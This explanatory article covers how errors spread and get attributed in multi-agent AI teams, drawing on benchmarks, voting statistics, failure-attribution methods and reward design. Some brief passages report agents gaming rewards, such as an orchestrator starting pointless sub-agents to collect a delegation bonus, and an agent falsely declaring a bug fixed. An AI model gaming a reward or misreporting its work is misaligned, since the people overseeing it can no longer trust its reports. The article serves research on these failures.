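Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate that distrusting all reports equally would not solve the problem. In one, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

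More suspicion helps here because the honest scouts eventually contradict the liar. Suppose three scouts report a speed of 60 on one route and the liar reports 20, while the alternative route has a speed of 55. A listener that averages all four reports gets 50 and takes the slower alternative, while one that rejects the outlier gets 60 and takes the faster route.

In the other experiment, groups of four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then vote. The facts that all members know favour the wrong option, while the facts that only one member knows favour the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

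Suppose four agents are choosing between diesel and electric buses for a city. All know the same three facts in favour of diesel, and each also knows a different fact in favour of electric. If every fact has equal weight, each agent starts with three points to one for diesel. Once they share everything, electric wins by four to three. But if each agent gives half weight to facts that a single colleague reports, it counts its own fact as one point and the other three as half a point each. Electric then gets 2.5 points, and diesel wins.

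Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less suspicious across the board would fix one failure and worsen the other. This conclusion rests on how the tasks are built, since neither experiment varied suspicion directly. Honest scouts contradict the lie, but nobody in the group contradicts the decisive fact. That fact is only unconfirmed, because no other member could have known it.

An orchestrator can give two sub-agents overlapping briefs so that errors show up as contradictions, though this duplicates some work. When only one sub-agent reports an important fact, the orchestrator should check the source before discounting the fact. It also needs the sub-agents' facts, not just their conclusions. If C reports only that diesel is the safer choice, the orchestrator can't weigh C's reasons against what the other sub-agents found.

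## How errors spread through the graph

When an orchestrator misses an error in a report, every later step that uses the report may inherit it. How often the run then fails depends mostly on how many parts have to be right and whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### When every part has to be right

Suppose the city's answer rests on five figures: purchase prices, route lengths, the electricity tariff, maintenance costs and the available subsidy. A separate sub-agent looks up each one and gets it wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and one wrong figure makes the answer wrong, the failure rate is

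1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 22.6%

Compared with a single agent that gets the whole question wrong 5 per cent of the time, the team has an error amplification factor of 22.6/5, or about 4.5.

If the orchestrator checks every figure and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, each figure is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The run then fails 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent of the time, which lowers the factor to just under 1.

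The factor of 4.5 depends heavily on the baseline. A single agent that looks up the same five figures, with the same 5 per cent risk each time, also fails 22.6 per cent of the time, which makes the factor 1, so splitting the work does not by itself raise the failure rate. If a longer context raised the single agent's error rate to 6 per cent per figure, it would fail 26.6 per cent of the time, more often than the team.

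Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. They assume that steps fail independently, given the length of the context and the amount of thinking, and that one failed step makes the whole task fail. A single agent's error rate rises as its context grows, while a team loses information at each handoff. They measured both effects on a ledger reconciliation task and predicted that a team would outperform a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. It did, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. The results are good evidence for multiplying error rates this way, though they come from one task and one model.

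The next table changes the other assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Failures without a check | Failures with a check |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Original example | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| Only three in ten wrong figures change the answer | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| The orchestrator spoils the plan or the answer in 2% of runs | 24.2% | 6.8% |
| Half of all attempted corrections fail | 22.6% | 14.1% |
| The check turns 1% of correct figures into wrong ones | 22.6% | 9.4% |

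The quality of the corrections matters a great deal. A figure that was hard to find once may be just as hard to find again, so corrections could plausibly fail half the time. Unequal error rates matter much less. If the average error rate stays at 5 per cent, the unchecked failure rate ranges from 22.6 per cent, when all five rates are equal, to 25 per cent, when all the risk is in one figure.

### When agents make the same mistakes

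Independence is doubtful when all the sub-agents are copies of one model. In the unchecked example, the failure rate must lie between 5 per cent, if all five errors always occur in the same runs, and 25 per cent, if no two ever do. Shared errors therefore lower the failure rate when every part has to be right, because they are concentrated in fewer runs.

Shared errors have the opposite effect on voting. Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them are:

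3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the two extra agents add nothing.

A simple model covers the cases between independent and perfectly correlated errors. In a share ρ of runs, all the agents are right or wrong together, and in the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then ρ, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates at the two extremes, weighted by ρ for perfect correlation and 1 − ρ for independence.

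| Correlation ρ | One or more of five figures wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a very large group wrong |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 0 | 22.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 20% |

The last column shows what Anchan and Sen call the shared-failure floor. More voters can remove the independent errors, but not the shared ones.

The same correlation can also arise because some questions are harder than others, and voting can then increase the error rate. Suppose each copy is wrong 60 per cent of the time on a quarter of the questions and about 7 per cent of the time on the rest, which averages 20 per cent. The majority of a very large group will be wrong on nearly every question in the hard quarter and right on nearly all the others, so its error rate will be about 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent.

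*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out an exception for open-ended questions. If two of five agents find the right answer and the other three make three different mistakes, the right answer still gets the most votes. The outcome of a vote therefore depends on both whether agents are wrong on the same questions and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

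### Evidence for shared errors

Some designs assume that agents' errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which relies on voting, assumes this of separate calls to a model with different random seeds. Different seeds vary the random choices a model makes as it writes, but they can't remove a misconception that all the copies share.

Anthropic found that copies of a model often make similar choices even when they have a lot of freedom. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents gave their first story the same title. When agents were free to build anything impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar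 failures.

These are shared choices, not measured errors, and the agents had the same or very similar instructions. Sub-agents with different instructions should vary more. But Anthropic reasonably infers that if one copy makes a bad decision in some situation, many others in the same situation will probably make it too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly, using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges with average correlation φ:

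k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this correlation, adding judges would never bring the total above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with the roughly 94 per cent predicted for independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Unanimous agreement among sub-agents is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than their number suggests.

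Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But other tasks show a similar shortfall. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three agents decided how prediction markets should be settled. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time, and their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. Their majority vote was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent if their errors had been independent.

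Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. Replacing copies of one strong model with several different strong models may therefore reduce shared errors less than expected.

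In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote evidently rejected many correct answers. An orchestrator could not have just picked the best model, because which model is best is only known after scoring.

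Shared errors weaken a check in the same way if the checker resembles the agent it checks. Anchan and Sen represent this by multiplying the share of errors a check catches by 1 − ρ, where ρ now measures the dependence between the two. With ρ = 0.4, a check that would catch 80 per cent of errors catches only 48 per cent, and the five-figure run fails 12.3 per cent of the time instead of 4.9. The formula is assumed rather than measured, but it gives a good reason to check against a source, a calculation or a test rather than rely only on another copy of the agent.

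### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The current version of the scaling study by Kim and colleagues defines two different amplification factors, and neither supports the claim, often attributed to the study, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

The task-level factor, which this article calls error amplification, is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. The 17.2 and the 4.4 are trace-level factors. The task-level column in the table uses the average success rates across all six benchmarks.

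| Design | Success rate | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A factor of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of these failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87. The factor also cannot be a ratio of total work, since independent teams took only 58 per cent more turns than single agents.

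The definition is also hard to reconcile with the results. Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures in independent teams, whose members never communicate, yet these teams have by far the highest factor. In their regression, the trace-level factor did not predict success by itself (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. Each design has the same value on every benchmark, so it is hard to separate the factor's effect from those of the designs' other differences.

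The task-level factor supports the claim that, on these benchmarks, teams whose members worked in isolation failed about 18 per cent more often on average than single agents, while centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. The trace-level factor supports at most a rough ranking of the designs by estimated wasted work, and is not a reason to expect 17 times as many wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues' separate measure of factual errors provides better evidence for the value of checking. Teams with an orchestrator or a debate had a factual error rate 22.7 per cent lower than single agents, while independent teams had a rate 4.6 per cent higher. In centralised teams, omissions fell from a baseline of up to 25.2 per cent to 8.3 per cent, but accumulated numerical errors fell only from a baseline of up to 24.1 per cent to 18.3 per cent. A real orchestrator may therefore catch far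 fewer wrong figures than the 80 per cent in the worked example.

### How a false claim travels

The calculation with five figures assumes each error stays where it began until the orchestrator combines the reports. In practice, agents read each other's output and build on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this like the spread of an infection. Its graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the first agent's output enters the second's context. In each round, an agent that has accepted a false claim passes it along each outgoing arrow with probability β and drops the claim itself with probability δ.

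While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βλ > δ

where λ is the spectral radius of the graph, roughly the number by which the paths through it multiply with each round. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four sub-agents, λ is 2. For five agents that all read one another, it is 4.

Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim in several kinds of team and fitted the model to its spread. In teams built around a hub, β was 0.67 and δ was zero, so agents almost never dropped the claim. In fully connected teams, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. With these values, the claim would spread in both of the five-agent teams above. Agents' own mistakes may spread at different rates, because they may be more or less convincing than a planted claim.

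An error's chance of spreading also depends on where it starts. With β at 0.67, an error in the orchestrator's plan has a 67 per cent chance of reaching any given sub-agent in the next round. An error by A has to pass through the orchestrator to reach C, so its chance of doing so in two rounds is 0.67², or 45 per cent. Errors that start in the orchestrator are therefore the worst, and the orchestrator is also a good place to stop errors that start elsewhere.

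The condition βλ > δ is of little use for studying how errors spread in a run that passes through each step only once. A graph without cycles always has λ = 0, so the formula predicts that no error will grow. That is true in the long run, because the graph ends, but an error can still reach every step downstream. In the original bus run, an error by B can reach C, D and the answer, while an error by D can reach only the answer.

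### Where a check stops most errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested where to place checks in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Singh and Pawar altered 346 of the researcher's figures, most of them by 15 to 40 per cent, before they reached the analyst.

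With no added check, 60.7 per cent of the false figures survived to the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4 per cent, and the same check after each handoff reduced it to only 16.2 per cent. The check between the researcher and the analyst alone flagged 75.4 per cent of the errors, and all three checks together flagged 76.9 per cent.

These results favour early checks, but less strongly than they appear to. The check at the end could flag errors but not correct them, so it could not lower the survival rate. A real orchestrator can send a faulty report back. The checks also compared figures with known reference values, which an orchestrator rarely has.

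Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined, because the last one caught only 10.7 per cent of errors. But that appears to be a percentage of all 346 errors, including those already corrected, and only 24.6 per cent were still present when the last check ran. The first check flagged many errors that the analyst then repeated. The analyst's output still contained 70.2 per cent of the false figures, against 92.2 per cent without checks. The share of errors that survived fell most after the second check. The first check's separate contribution remains unclear because no run used that check alone.

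In a separate test that gives a cleaner comparison of timing, Singh and Pawar used an automatic matcher to search each agent's output for the false figures. The matcher found 91.9 per cent of them in the researcher's output and 67.1 per cent in the reviewer's. GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures, found 72.0 per cent and 50.9 per cent. Some of the decline may be harmless, since a writer can leave a false figure out of the report. But a false price is easier to check against its source than a sentence about "rising cost pressures" based on that price.

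For branching graphs, Singh and Pawar recommend checking wherever parallel results come together. The bus run suggests also checking just before an output goes to several agents. If the orchestrator discovers only at the end that B's route lengths are wrong, it has to repeat B, C, D and the answer, which takes 13 minutes. If it finds the error as soon as B reports, it has to repeat only B's four minutes of work. Checking an agent's output as soon as it reports saves nine minutes when B is wrong, four when A or C is wrong, and one when D is wrong. If all four are equally likely to err, a single check saves the most time on average after B.

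B is on the critical path, so if that check takes a minute, the answer arrives a minute later, unless C starts work on the unchecked figures in the meantime. Checking A for a minute would delay nothing, since A reports at minute 7 and D can't start until minute 10.

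## Finding which sub-agent caused a failure or a success

Suppose the city acts on the answer, and then an engineer notices that the depot cannot charge the new buses. It is too late for a check, so someone has to go through the logs and work out which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The developer can use the result to decide whether to change the orchestrator's briefs, C's tools or something else. It is easy to blame the wrong agent, because the one that wrote an absurd figure may have copied it from another agent's report.

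### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work has kept. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change in response. Call the new trajectory τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

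Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

In the bus run, B might measure a line wrongly, so that C plans too few chargers and D's total is too low. Correcting B's measurement would fix the run. D might also fix it by detecting that the figures don't fit together, but B's mistake comes first. Choosing the earliest mistake therefore helps separate the source of an error from its later symptoms.

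The definition depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. If B left out the empty trips because the brief never mentioned them, the decisive error is in the brief. The orchestrator would also have avoided the failure if it had asked two sub-agents to measure the routes, but few people would call it a mistake to ask only one.

"Earliest" is also less clear when agents work in parallel. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at a time, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps that assumption. In the bus run, A and B work at the same time. Suppose A's prices and B's distances are both slightly wrong, and it takes both errors to change the recommendation. Correcting either one would rescue the run, so the blame falls on whichever agent made its error first, even though neither used the other's work.

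### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failure logs of 127 agent teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and each of these teams produced one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels and discussed these until they agreed. The labels are their judgements about what a correction would have done, which they did not test by rerunning the teams with the correction in place.

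Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake it saw, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over the two kinds of team, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

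| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Two different methods achieved the 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and the 14.2 per cent in identifying the decisive step, although the abstract attributes both figures to "the best method". A model that read the whole log had enough context to name the agent, but it did worse than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

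Such unreliable verdicts may still be useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the experts. A developer could reasonably start work on that agent without trusting the verdict on any single run, provided the method doesn't tend to select whichever agent is most active.

### Results since 2025

The next table gives more recent results on Who&When. In every row, the model was not given the correct answer, and a step prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact step. The GPT-4o figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). In RAFFLES, one model proposes a cause and others criticise the proposal. CHIEF (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues,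 2026) and Adaptive Influence Graphs first turn the log into a graph.

| Method | Model | Generated teams: step | Generated teams: agent | Magentic-One: step | Magentic-One: agent |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| All at once | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| All at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 26.0% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Step by step | Claude Opus 5 | 42.4% | 54.4% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
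| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6% | – | 22.4% | – |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| CHIEF | Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% | 64.3% | 19.0% | 51.7% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2% | 65.1% | 24.1% | 60.3% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Most of the progress in identifying the decisive step has come from better models. On the generated teams, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5 raised accuracy from 13.5 to 46.4 per cent when the model read the whole log at once. Adaptive Influence Graphs added another 8.8 points, or 11 of the 125 logs that Opus 5 processed. On Magentic-One, the same method found the decisive step in 17 of 58 logs, compared with 13 for Opus 5 with the raw log. The gains from the graphs are encouraging but small enough that a different set of logs could easily change the ranking.

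Comparisons between papers often mix results from methods that are given the correct answer with results from methods that are not. CHIEF's headline result for the generated teams, 52.0 per cent, is with the answer supplied. Adaptive Influence Graphs with Opus 5 also scores 52.0 per cent with the answer, slightly less than it scores without the answer. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 53.2 per cent on the same logs, also for a method that uses the correct answer.

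Allowing near misses can also make a method look more accurate than it is. Bakish and colleagues located 84 per cent of the decisive steps in the generated teams' logs to within three steps either way. These logs average fewer than nine steps, so a guess at the middle step is within three steps of most others. Zhang and colleagues left these logs out of their own near-miss test for this reason.

Who&When Pro, a much larger successor, avoids the labelling problem by using failures that were caused deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that errors were inserted into successful runs and that only the runs that then failed were kept, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures still have more than one acceptable answer.

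Inserted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model on labelled logs, using only the frequencies of words and short strings of characters. The model found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of the inserted failures they tested, but in only 37.5 per cent of failures from the generated teams of Who&When and 27.1 per cent of those in TraceElephant, another collection of natural failures.

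The natural collections have far fewer examples to learn from, and TraceElephant's logs are several times longer, which probably explains part of the difference. But the score of a Qwen model with no training on the task also fell, from about 62 per cent on inserted errors to 18 and 24 per cent on the natural ones. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and withheld the original question, their model still found 86.8 per cent of the inserted errors. Inserted errors therefore seem to differ from the surrounding text in wording or format. According to *BLADE* (2026), the files also contain metadata that reveals where the errors are, which an evaluator has to remove.

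### Rebuilding a graph from a flat log

A flat log lists messages in time order, so the symptom of an error may appear many messages after its cause. Adaptive Influence Graphs are meant to recover the links between them.

A model called the builder starts with an empty graph. It has tools to read the log, one step or a range of steps at a time, and to add and change nodes. One node holds the user's question and another holds the final answer. Each of the other nodes covers one or more consecutive steps by a single agent and points to those steps in the log. If the agent did the work itself, the node also records what the agent received, what it produced, and whether it created that output or only passed it on.

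The builder then adds an inheritance edge from an earlier node to a later one only if the later agent reused something from the earlier node in a way connected with the failure. A note on the edge describes what the agent reused and how that went wrong. In an example from a simpler version of the method, the user had asked about shipping a DVD to Colombia, but the first message in the log described the task as debugging an "unknown language json" error. One edge runs from that message to the next agent, which invented a bug to fit the description. Another runs from the same message to the last agent, which declared the bug fixed and never returned to the DVD.

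A critic checks that the graph is connected and has no cycles, and that each node agrees with the steps it cites. A refiner repairs any faults, for up to three rounds.

The last model, the reader, works backwards from a suspicious node along the inheritance edges. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if that node's output in the raw log contains the error described on the edge. When no incoming edge explains the problem, the reader names the agent and step responsible. In the DVD example, this procedure would lead from the false claim of success directly to the opening message.

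The result resembles a dependency graph that keeps only the harmful dependencies. However, the edges are a model's estimates of what influenced what, and nobody tested them by removing a step and rerunning the team.

Bakish and colleagues measured what each part of the method adds. The table gives exact step accuracy on the generated teams when the method is not given the correct answer.

| What the model works from | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
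| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Raw log | 46.4% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Log grouped by agent | 48.8% | 48.4% | 45.2% |
| Simple influence graph | 52.0% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Adaptive graph, given as one text | 50.4% | – | – |
| Adaptive graph, explored with tools | 55.2% | 54.0% | 53.2% |

For the two weaker models, by far the largest gain comes from the grouped log, which only joins an agent's consecutive steps under one heading and has no information about influence. The full method adds another six to eight points. With Opus 5, the adaptive graph did worse than the simple one until the reader could explore it with tools, so being able to explore evidently matters. The ablation doesn't include a reader that explores the grouped log with the same tools, so we can't tell how much of the final gain depends on the graph.

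CHIEF provides a second test. It divides the log into subtasks, draws the dependencies between them, and has a model write what each subtask should have achieved. It then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short and discards errors that a later step corrected. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the correct answer supplied, the graph alone raised step accuracy on the generated teams from 13.5 to 24.6 per cent, and the full procedure raised it to 52.0. But on the long Magentic-One logs, the graph alone lowered agent accuracy from 50.0 to 37.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that dense structure overloads a model that has no guidance on using it.

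The benefit may also shrink as models improve. When Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF with Opus 5 without giving it the correct answer, it scored 45.2 per cent on the generated teams, about the same as Opus 5 scored by reading the raw log.

### When correcting one mistake changes nothing

All these methods look for one decisive error, but some failures have none. Suppose a table lists both the depot's present electrical capacity and its capacity after a future upgrade. C and D separately read the table and mistake the future figure for the present one. C uses it to plan the chargers, and D uses it to price the electricity supply. Either mistake alone would ruin the answer, so correcting only one doesn't rescue the run, and neither counts as decisive.

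Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The same difficulty arose in testing dependencies, where D seemed not to need the route lengths because it had received them twice. Who&When Pro can't contain a failure of this kind, because its developers made each failure by inserting a single error into a run that had succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues' definition is ambiguous here, because the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means that D also reads the table correctly once C has, then C's mistake becomes decisive, but only because C acted first. On that reading, the earliest mistake in almost any run would be decisive, since all later actions would be correct.

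When no single correction can reverse a failure, DCFA instead attributes the failure to the step whose correction would reduce it most. In its worked example, a question about the programming language Unlambda, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8 and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, another agent made up a solution based on those definitions. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem, so DCFA attributes the failure to step 12.

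If the outcome is scored only as pass or fail, this rule can't distinguish between C and D, because the run still fails when either one alone is corrected. In practice, DCFA scores steps differently, by having a model write a corrected version of the whole log and then applying the corrections one at a time from the beginning, estimating the outcome after each. In the depot case, applying C's correction changes nothing, and then applying D's makes the run succeed. D would get all the credit for the success, and therefore all the blame for the original failure, only because its step comes after C's.

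### The Shapley value

Averaging over every possible order removes this dependence on who acted first. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the 1950s for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For a set N of n mistakes, let v(S) be the probability of failure when only the mistakes in S are present. The share of mistake i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

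The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the mistakes in S come before i, and the second is the increase in the chance of failure when i is added to S.

C's and D's mistakes can be added in two orders. In either order, the first mistake added raises the chance of failure from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each mistake raises it by ½ on average.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) examines the opposite situation, in which a run fails only if both steps go wrong. In either order, the first mistake adds nothing and the second adds everything, so each step again gets a share of ½.

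| | Either mistake ruins the answer | Only both together ruin it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| C's mistake alone | Failure | Success |
| D's mistake alone | Failure | Success |
| Both mistakes | Failure | Failure |
| Decisive errors | None | Both, so the earlier gets the blame |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Equal shares are fair in both cases, but the developer can't tell from them whether one repair will be enough. To find out, the developer also needs the outcomes in the first three rows.

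Finding those outcomes takes many runs because n steps have 2ⁿ combinations. That is 16 combinations for four steps and more than a million for 20. Model outputs are also partly random, so a single rerun of a combination is weak evidence of how often it fails. With 20 reruns, the estimated failure rate can have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

*Causal Agent Replay* reduces the number of combinations by sampling random orders. For a run of 20 steps, 50 orders with 20 reruns of each combination would still take about 19,000 runs. A simpler method, FAMAS, reruns a failed task several times and compares the actions in the different runs. It used about 432,000 tokens for each Magentic-One log, 20 times as many as reading the log once. When given the correct answer, it found 41.4 per cent of the decisive steps, well above any of the graph methods. Reruns may also be impossible if a website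 has since changed or a sub-agent has already sent an email.

*Causal Agent Replay* keeps some steps as they were and lets the agents choose the others again, so it doesn't require a known correct action. The shares then measure how much the original mistakes raised the chance of failure above what it would be if the agents chose again. Suppose the capacity table is so confusing that C and D would each misread it 30 per cent of the time. If both choose again, the run still fails with a probability of 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. Holding either mistake in place makes failure certain, so the two original mistakes share only the remaining 49 points, 24.5 each. The other 51 points are a risk in every run of this team, and a clearer table would reduce that risk more than any change to C or D.

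An approach that needs less computation is to have a model infer from the text how the agents' contributions combined. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two errors in such a method. The method sometimes missed that either of two routes was enough to produce a result, and it sometimes penalised agents unequally for a failure they shared. It's also hard to know when shares of credit or blame are right, because complex teams have no known true division to compare them with.

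### Dividing one reward among many agents

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that teams of agents mostly lack a way to turn a diagnosis into changes in how they work. Training is one way to make such changes, but it raises the same problem of working out which agent's choices caused the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A team usually gets one score for its final answer, even though several agents made hundreds of choices to reach it.

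The simplest solution is to give every sub-agent the team's score, but sub-agents learn slowly this way. Suppose a run succeeds only if every sub-agent is right, and each is independently right 80 per cent of the time. When one sub-agent does its job correctly, a team of four succeeds 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). A team of 20 succeeds only 1.4 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁹), so the sub-agent's good work is almost never rewarded.

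*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes treating success and failure differently. When the team succeeds, the method divides the reward among the agents using Shapley values. When the team fails, the reward is zero, so the shares must add up to zero, which could penalise an agent that tried to repair the damage along with the one that caused it. For failures, the method therefore looks for the earliest harmful message and trains the agent to prefer a better alternative. This gives the agent something specific to learn, but it depends on finding the right message, which current methods often fail to do.

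Moonshot AI avoided most of the problem of dividing credit among agents when it trained Kimi K2.5 to run teams. It updated only the orchestrator and used fixed copies of earlier models as sub-agents. Training treated the sub-agents' reports as information the orchestrator received, like search results, rather than as choices to reward. Moonshot did this because a final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents failed, or wrong even if some did their jobs.

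The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf rewards the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

An invented example shows why the extra rewards are there. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator succeeds 40 per cent of the time when it works alone and 30 per cent when it delegates, because it is still bad at delegating. A success is worth 1 and each extra reward is worth 0.2.

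| What the orchestrator does | Success only | With r_parallel | With both bonuses |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Delegates real subtasks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Works alone but starts pointless sub-agents | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the reward counts only success, the orchestrator learns to work alone and never gets the practice that might make delegation worthwhile. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. The bonus for parallel work encourages delegation, but the orchestrator can also collect it by starting sub-agents that contribute nothing, a problem Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. In the example, pointless sub-agents finish no subtasks, so real delegation scores higher once the completion bonus is added.

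The completion bonus doesn't measure whether a subtask was useful. In the example, an orchestrator that did the real work itself and gave the sub-agents only trivial tasks would score 0.80 if they finished them all, which is higher than the score for real delegation. Reducing both weights to zero by the end of training removes this incentive, so delegation then increases the reward only if it improves the final answers.

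Keeping the sub-agents fixed while training the orchestrator also has drawbacks. A good brief scores badly if the sub-agent that receives it makes a mistake, so training needs many runs to average out these mistakes. The orchestrator can learn to write briefs that these particular sub-agents handle well and to check the reports they tend to get wrong, but its training does not improve the sub-agents.

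## Sub-agents that share files, budgets or machines

Tracing credit or blame through a run is easiest when agents affect one another only through briefs and reports. Anthropic's research system comes close to this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that the system's sub-agents work on different questions and change nothing in a shared environment. But coding agents often edit the same program, and agents of any kind may share a budget or a machine. A sub-agent can then spoil the work of a sibling it never briefed and whose output it never read.

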